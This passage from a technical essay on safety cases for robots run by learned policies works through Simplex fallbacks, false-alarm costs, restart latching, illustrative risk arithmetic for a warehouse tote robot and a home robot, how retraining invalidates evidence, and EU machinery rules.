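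None of the hazards involved people. A rollback returns the arm to a waypoint, a position it held when the risk looked low, but a person may have moved there since. A picker walking at 1.6 m/s covers 16 m in ten seconds. Lou and colleagues state that a waypoint is not a formal certificate of safety and that a rollback cannot undo changes to the scene. SafeLoop also makes a new decision once a second, which causes the delay calculated above. On the tote robot, it could reduce dropped totes and jammed arms while the scanner and the protective stop continue to protect people.

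### Whether a learned fallback can be the trusted controller

The original Simplex design requires the trusted controller to be verified before use, which seems to rule out a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that verification.

Before the robot carries out the policy's next movement, the fallback proposes a sequence of commands that would bring the robot to a safe state afterwards. The decision module simulates the sequence to check that it is safe. If it passes, the robot makes the policy's movement and stores the sequence. If it fails, the robot carries out the sequence it stored a step earlier, which has already passed. The fallback can therefore be unreliable without putting anyone in danger. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the architecture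 is safe. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the networks occasionally output unsafe commands.

The proof requires trust in the checker and its model of the world instead of in the fallback. Equations of flight predict an F-16's path well, but a startled picker's movements can't be predicted that way. If the checker assumes that the picker could walk in any direction at 1.6 m/s, the check is much the same as the separation calculation. The check also needs a reliable measurement of the picker's position.

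A learned fallback could still be useful between the policy and the protective stop. In a kitchen, it could propose putting a hot pan down, and a checker could reject any path that was too fast or passed too close to someone. If the fallback proposed nothing acceptable, a stored stop would take over. The fallback should not be the last layer of protection, because nobody could then show what happens when it is wrong, and relying on it would make it a learned safety function.

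### Needless stops and restarting

If each of the 100 tote robots has 3 false alarms an hour and stops for one minute each time, the fleet loses 25,000 operating hours a year, equivalent to having 5 robots idle all year. If a worker also has to spend 5 minutes on every stop, that takes 125,000 working hours a year, or about 70 full-time jobs.

A milder response to uncertain alarms would save most of this time. If the arms slowed to a quarter of their speed for 10 seconds while the monitor checked new images, each false alarm would delay the work by about 7.5 seconds. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes another approach, Neural Simplex, in which the trusted controller sends some information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary switches.

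People also disable protection that interrupts them too often. Hobbs and colleagues report that, during the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot told researchers a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. The developers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". To find out what pilots would accept, researchers had them dive towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. The developers used these flights to set a rule that the system should act only in the last 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to avoid a collision.

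Auto GCAS also has an off switch, which increased pilots' trust in it. An off switch is reasonable for a pilot, whose own life is most at risk, but a picker who tilts a scanner to keep the robot working endangers everybody else in the aisle. The warehouse company could let supervisors turn off an unrated monitor that causes too many stops, but ensure that the robot cannot run without its scanner. It should log every such change, since frequent requests to turn off a monitor are good evidence that its threshold is wrong.

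Needless stops can injure people as well. In August 2024 Cruise issued another recall, *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), for 1,194 vehicles that might brake suddenly when a car or cyclist came up behind them. A mobile robot that brakes hard in front of a picker pushing a loaded trolley creates the same hazard.

The rules for restarting determine whether the protection lasts as long as the danger. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the triggering condition clears, from latched ones, which wait for a separate release condition. With an unlatched stop, a picker shifting from foot to foot at the edge of the zone could make the arms start and stop repeatedly. ASTM calls this chattering and recommends preventing it by design. The tote robot could wait until the zone has been clear for two seconds before restarting.

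Even then, an automatic restart is acceptable only if the sensors would detect anyone still inside the zone, including someone crouching. Otherwise a worker has to press reset from outside the zone, with a full view of it. The reset should only permit a restart, and a separate command should start the arms. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* describes a more convenient method for some collaborative arms, where a person resumes work by pushing the arm itself within a zone set up for collaboration. This would be a poor choice for the tote robot, because the person restarting it would be within reach of arms that can move at 1.0 m/s.

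After a stop, the robot should also discard any movements the policy had already planned and plan again from a new image, because the scene may have changed. If the same alarm returns immediately, the robot should stay stopped and call someone. After contact with a person, it should stay stopped until a trained worker has checked the person, inspected the robot and saved the recordings.

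## A worked assessment of a warehouse robot and a home robot

An assessor of the tote robot has to add up the risk that remains after each protection is applied. The figures below for this robot are illustrative, and a real assessor would replace them with measurements from the site.

For this calculation, the assessor assumes that whenever someone enters the zone, the policy is commanding a movement that would injure them. This is almost certainly too pessimistic, but the builder has no evidence for a milder assumption.

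### The moving arms

Let λ be the hourly rate of events that could injure someone. It is at most

$$\lambda \le \lambda_D + r\,u + n\,b$$

Here λ_D is the rate of dangerous failures of the safety functions that keep the arms away from people. People enter the zone r times an hour, and u is the fraction of entries in which those functions would not protect the person even when they work as designed. The last term covers totes that fall later. The robot makes n placements an hour, and b is the probability that a placement leaves a tote where it could fall on someone. The first two terms do not depend on how the policy behaves around people, because the assessor has set the probability of a harmful movement to 1.

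At the upper edge of PL d, the protective stop has a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁶ an hour. Over the fleet's 500,000 hours a year, that gives at most 0.5 such failures on average, and up to a 39% chance of at least one in any year. The harsh assumption is that each failure injures the next person to enter, about 15 minutes later, and that the company then takes the robot out of service. In practice, some people would walk past while the arms were out of reach, so there would be fewer injuries than failures. The assessor should not also subtract the failures that the scanner's self-tests catch, because the performance level calculation normally allows for those tests already.

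The same assessment applies to the speed limit and the restart interlock. Giving the policy no credit for safe behaviour means assuming that it will exceed the speed limit as soon as the function enforcing that limit fails. Three functions, each at the highest failure rate PL d permits, could together have up to 1.5 dangerous failures a year.

A certifier can attest to these failure rates, and to the stopping distances, although the policy knows nothing of people.

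The second term is harder. Suppose that in one entry in 10,000 the person is somewhere the sensors cannot detect, such as behind a carried tote. That gives 4 × 10⁻⁴ events an hour, or 200 a year across the fleet, far more than the electronics failures. To bring this term down to 10⁻⁶ an hour, u must be at most one in 4 million. Showing that by counting would take the fleet six years of entries with no undetected person.

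Measuring sensor coverage is a much quicker way to support the claim. An engineer can place a test piece at points 10 cm apart across a zone 3 m square, which is about 900 points, and repeat this at four heights for a total of about 3,600 measurements. The measurements are made with the arms and the largest tote in each position that might block a sensor. They produce a map of the gaps in coverage, and the builder then has to close each gap or keep people out of it.

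### The tote that falls later

An overhanging tote deserves more attention than the arms because the protective stop cannot help someone who walks under the tote after the robot has left. A 10 kg tote that falls 1.5 m also lands with about 147 joules, roughly 15 times the energy of the arm and the same tote moving at 1.0 m/s.

Suppose the builder reports 1,000 placements without an overhang. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of placements could be bad. At 60 placements an hour, that is up to 0.18 bad placements an hour, or 90,000 a year for the fleet. A monitor that catches nine in ten of them would leave up to 0.018 an hour, which is still 18,000 times a rate of 10⁻⁶ an hour.

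The 0.3% is only an upper bound, and most overhanging totes never fall on anyone. But even if only one in 1,000 hit somebody, the rate with the monitor would be 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, or 9 people a year, which is still 18 times too high. The builder would also have to justify the figure of one in 1,000. Testing the policy for longer is unlikely to help either. Without the monitor, the builder would need 180 million placements with no overhang, which would take the fleet six years. A policy that misplaced even one tote in 100,000 would fail this test after about 17 hours on average.

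Changing the shelf avoids the problem. A raised lip stops a tote behind it from sliding out, although a tote left across the lip may be no safer than before. Rollers that slope towards the back of the shelf could fix that by carrying the tote inwards until its front edge drops behind the lip. The engineer can test this by hand, without running the policy, by leaving the heaviest tote at every overhang in steps of 2 cm, dragging its contents to the front and pulling on it as a picker would.

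The shelf passes if every tote either settles behind the lip or falls at once. If a tote falls at once, the robot is still there, and it would have stopped before releasing the tote if anyone had been in the protective zone. In that case, the lip has turned a delayed hazard into one that the existing protection mostly covers. The claim no longer depends on how well the policy places totes, so the result would hold even if b were 1 before the change.

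If the company can't alter the shelves, it could check each placement independently with a light beam that runs along the front of each shelf and connects to the safety controller. Every tote interrupts the beam on its way in, and the beam should be clear again once the gripper has withdrawn. If the beam is still interrupted, the robot stays in place, sounds a warning and calls a worker.

This arrangement also tests the sensor at every placement. If a tote goes in and the beam registers nothing, the safety controller treats the sensor as failed and halts the robot. Suppose the check meets PL d and the assessment gives the policy no credit, assuming that it leaves every tote overhanging. A dangerous failure would let through at most one bad tote before the next placement revealed it, so bad totes would get through at a rate of at most 10⁻⁶ an hour. If a technician instead tested the sensor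 once every 20 working hours, a failure would go unnoticed for 10 hours on average and let through 600 totes, raising the maximum rate to 6 × 10⁻⁴ an hour at the same performance level.

The table collects these upper limits. They count events that could injure someone, not injuries.

| Source of risk | Events per hour | Events per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of the stop, speed limit or restart interlock | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 |
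| Undetected position, one entry in 10,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 200 |
| Undetected position, one entry in 4 million | 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 |
| Overhanging tote after 1,000 clean placements | 0.18 | 90,000 |
| The same, with a monitor that catches nine in ten | 0.018 | 9,000 |
| The same, with a beam tested at every placement | 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 |

With the gaps closed and the beam fitted, the total is 5 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, or 2.5 events a year. The company has to judge whether that rate is acceptable by how badly each event could hurt someone, because PL d limits only the failures of one function. The company could reduce the harm further by storing heavy totes on the lowest shelves.

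### The same robot in a home

Now suppose a company puts the same robot and policy in a home with a four-year-old. The robot hands people things and carries hot food, and nobody controls who comes into the kitchen.

The case fails at the context of use, before the assessor calculates anything. The warehouse argument applies to working adults on a level floor, so it does not cover a child. ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025) also excludes consumer products for household use, so the certificate for the arms does not support a claim about this kitchen.

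The scanner's electronics should fail no more often in a kitchen than in a warehouse, so λ_D carries over. But rewriting the context to include the child would not be enough, because the case would fail again at the next step, the strategy. The warehouse argument is that the arms stop before anyone comes within reach. A robot that hands over a cup has to let someone within reach, so the builder would have to switch the protection off when it matters most.

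Even without handovers, u would be much larger. Suppose the robot works 700 hours a year, someone approaches it 30 times an hour, and one approach in 20 is from a position the sensors don't cover, because the child is crawling under the table or climbing on a chair. This home would have 1,050 such approaches a year, five times as many as the whole warehouse fleet at one entry in 10,000. The map of gaps would be out of date as soon as someone moved a chair, and a four-year-old is unlikely to follow a rule about where to stand.

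Stopping is itself a hazard when the robot carries hot food, because the food can spill. Tsai and colleagues cite a test in which a fixed arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilting the water by 22.3 degrees and spilling it. When the controller allowed for the liquid's motion, the stop took 0.87 seconds and the tilt fell to 5.3 degrees. If the tote robot's arms braked evenly from 1.0 m/s in those times, the separation distance would be about 2.1 m for the 0.73-second stop and 2.4 m for the 0.87-second stop. Few kitchens have that much room, so the robot would have to move much more slowly or carry food only in closed containers.

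Like the overhanging tote, a hot pan in the kitchen can remain a hazard after the robot puts it down and starts another task. Tsai and colleagues argue that a safety obligation should last until the surroundings are safe again, even if the task has ended. The warehouse builder can fit every shelf with a beam, but a pan can end up on any surface in a home.

A home robot therefore needs a different case, probably one that limits the force of contact. An arm with an effective mass of 3 kg moving at 0.25 m/s would strike an adult's chest with about 66 N, less than a quarter of ISO's limit for a brief impact. This is promising, but the volunteers behind ISO's pressure limits included no children, and an arm at worktop height would hit a four-year-old's head rather than their chest. The maker would have to find or establish limits for a child's head before relying on this argument.

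Standards for home robots do not yet supply those numbers. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher, has criticised the proposed revision of ISO 13482 because it covers hazard identification and risk assessment but sets no limits and proposes no test methods for people and robots working together. The revision's status is unclear from public listings. Intertek's *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300* already refers to a 2026 edition, whereas ISO still listed a final draft in June. BSI released a draft of a separate standard for household robots, IEC 63682, for comment as *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026).

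The maker also has to establish which EU law applies. The EU's Machinery Regulation exempts household appliances covered by the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, and it is debatable whether a two-armed robot is a household appliance. Where the regulation applies, it requires warnings about risks that remain despite safe design and safeguards, so a "keep away from children" label can't replace either one.

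### What survives retraining

If the supplier retrains the tote robot's policy every month on new recordings, each new set of weights may change any of the policy's movements. The amount of evidence the builder has to collect again depends on what the safety case is based on.

| The case rests on | Evidence that survives new weights | Evidence to collect again |
|---|---|---|
| Independent protection | Failure rates, stopping distances, tests with the worst commands, shelf tests | How often the robot stops, and whether it now does anything the hazard analysis left out |
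| A learned person detector | Miss rates, if the detector, cameras and thresholds are unchanged | All miss rates if the detector shares retrained layers with the policy, and checks for new arm positions that block the cameras |
| The policy itself | The hazard list and the test scenarios | Every result about how the robot moves near people |

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) gives a general reason for these differences. In its account, an update that keeps to a component's agreed interface may need only local checks, whereas a change to the boundary between components can invalidate several claims. The tote robot's safety controller accepts any command and applies the same limits to each one, so new weights don't change that boundary.

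A speed limit applied to a policy's output can change when the policy is retrained, even if nobody edits the limit. Many policies output numbers on a standard scale, and a table of statistics from the training data converts them into real movements. Suppose an output of 1 means 0.8 m/s, and an engineer caps the output at 1. If the new recordings contain faster movements, retraining may update the table so that 1 means 1.2 m/s, and the same cap then permits a speed 50% higher. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) warns that engineers need to recheck limits set on the old scale after such an update. The update does not affect a limit that the safety controller applies to speed measured at the joints.

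Monthly retraining also limits the evidence that each version of the policy can accumulate. The fleet runs about 42,000 hours a month. If no version lasts longer than a month, even a record with no injuries can't support a claimed injury rate below 7 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is about 70 times the upper limit of PL d. To support a lower rate, the builder would need to argue that evidence from earlier versions applies to the current one.

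Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how far such an argument can go. Let p be an upper bound on the old version's probability of failure per entry, α the assessor's doubt about that bound, and c the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Before any tests of the new version, its expected probability of failure could be as high as

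$$1-(c-\alpha)(1-p)$$

This holds whenever c is greater than α. With p at 0.001, α at 1% and c at 90%, the assessor can be sure only that both beliefs are true with a probability of at least 0.89. The most pessimistic assumption for the remaining 11% is that the new version always fails, which gives an expected failure probability of 0.11. After 10 tests without a failure, the figure falls to 0.005, and after 1,000 it falls to 0.00104. It never goes below 0.001, because nothing in the assessor's beliefs supports a better figure. For the tote fleet, 0.001 would mean 2,000 failures a year, so this argument could help to show that a new version still places totes well, but not that it is safe near people.

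Littlewood and colleagues prove that applying the old version's estimate to a new version can be too optimistic, even if the new version is certainly no worse. Suppose the old version was equally likely to be perfect or to fail half the time. If that estimate is applied to the new version, ten clean tests almost rule out the bad possibility and leave an expected failure rate of 0.05%. But suppose retraining would have turned the bad version into one that fails 5% of the time. Such a version often passes ten tests, so the expected failure rate after ten clean tests is 1.9%, nearly 40 times as high.

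*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that the same reasoning applies when a system moves to a new environment. If an assessor were only 10% confident that the tote policy would do no worse in a kitchen, the formula would give an expected failure probability of 0.91, and the warehouse record would provide almost no evidence about how the policy would perform in the home.

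An average can also hide new failures caused by retraining. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes the general point: "Successful adaptation is not evidence that safety survived the update." Even if retraining cuts failures from 40 to 20 in 1,000 recorded scenes, 15 of those 20 may be scenes that the old policy handled. The builder should therefore compare the versions scene by scene and investigate each new failure.

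### How rules and makers treat updates now

Under the Machinery Regulation, a changed machine needs a new conformity assessment if the change is a "substantial modification". The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* welcomes the definition as a clearer test than the old directive offered. A substantial modification is a physical or digital change, made after the machine is on the market or in service, that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also call for either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety controls, or extra measures for stability or strength.

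Many retrained policies would not meet this definition. If the tote robot's supplier planned monthly updates from the start, they are not substantial modifications. If the warehouse company retrained the policy itself and the existing protective zone still covered every movement, that update would probably not be a substantial modification either. It probably would be if the new policy swung long poles around and the company had to enlarge the zone and reprogram the safety controller. This is my reading of the definition, applied to an invented robot, and official guidance is still being prepared. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, lists substantial modification and AI-powered safety functions among the topics for the working groups on the guide to the regulation.

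Medical regulators have gone further in planning for updates. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) cites joint principles from US, Canadian and British regulators on "predetermined change control plans" for devices that use machine learning. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. A robot supplier could sensibly write a similar plan, listing which changes need only a standard set of tests and which need a new assessment.

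The robot's body can change too. Ticong (2026), in *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*, reports that Agility's engineers have shown a Digit swapping one pair of hands for another in the laboratory, and that the company plans autonomous tool changes. Switching grippers mid-shift changes the robot's stopping distance, its contact pressure and perhaps its sensors' view, even though the policy's weights stay the same. Agility expects to gather operational and safety data from early units before deploying the robot widely, which is sensible provided the company records which software and hands produced the data.

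### What to record

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists changes that can invalidate a deployment claim without an obvious failure, including recalibrated sensors, new payloads, new users and altered network services. It recommends an impact analysis for each safety-relevant change, followed by targeted tests for minor changes and a wider evaluation for major ones, so the builder doesn't have to repeat the whole certification after every change.

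The builder can do an impact analysis only if they know which evidence depends on which part. The record for each test result should identify the policy weights, the conversion statistics, the safety controller's program, the sensor positions and the gripper. When one of these changes, the builder marks the results that depend on it as out of date. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* also proposes this rule. For example, moving the tote robot's scanner reopens the claims about detection and stopping but doesn't affect the shelf tests. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) suggests collecting the reopened claims in one package with the differences between the models, the monitor logs and the incident reports, and estimating how much work it will take to support each claim again.

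The builder also has to control who makes changes. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls for written procedures for requesting and reviewing changes and for verifying that each system has the intended configuration. For the fleet, this means checking that all 100 robots run the approved weights. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds timestamps, release approvals and a way to return to the previous version. If somebody has replaced a gripper in the meantime, the evidence gathered for the previous version no longer applies, even after the old weights are restored.

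Field reports should include events without injuries, because these are much more common than injuries. The warehouse company should record each protective stop with its stopping distance, each person whom an overhead camera detected and the scanner missed, each overhanging tote, and each time someone disabled a protection. It should also log operating hours and entries for each version, since a count of near misses means little without them. The site is responsible for part of this work. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) describes a US standard, ANSI/A3 R15.08-3, on what users of industrial mobile robots must do in daily operation.

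EU law requires the manufacturer to keep the technical documentation for at least ten years and, where necessary, a register of complaints, faulty machines and recalls. Authorities can ask for source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance. A file of network weights hardly fits the regulation's definition of source code, which has to be understandable to humans, so the training data and test records are likely to matter more. EU countries must also report accidents and serious "close calls" to the European Commission, which considers them when it revises the list of machines that need stricter assessment.

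### Questions for an assessor

Tsai and colleagues argue that an assurance claim should state the outcome it protects, the evidence and assumptions behind it, who may change or bypass the protection, and which recovery remains possible. An assessor can turn these items into questions for the builder. If the builder gives any of the answers on the right, the assessor should withhold approval until the builder has a better one.

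| Question | Answer that should stop approval |
|---|---|
| Which function, standard and use does the certificate cover? | "The robot has a certificate," or a warehouse certificate for a home |
| What protects someone if the policy issues the worst possible command? | "It has never done that" |
| Where can a person be without the sensors detecting them? | "Nowhere," with no measurements |
| What can hurt someone after the robot has left? | "Nothing, because it stops when people come near" |
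| How many encounters with people does the test record contain, and of what types? | A number of operating hours |
| What happens to the load, and to anyone touching the robot, when it stops? | "It stops safely," with no tests under load or in contact |
| Who or what can switch a protection off? | A learned detector whose miss rate nobody has measured |
| Which versions of the software and hardware produced this evidence? | "An earlier version, but the new one is better" |
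| What will make you withdraw the robot from service? | "An injury" |
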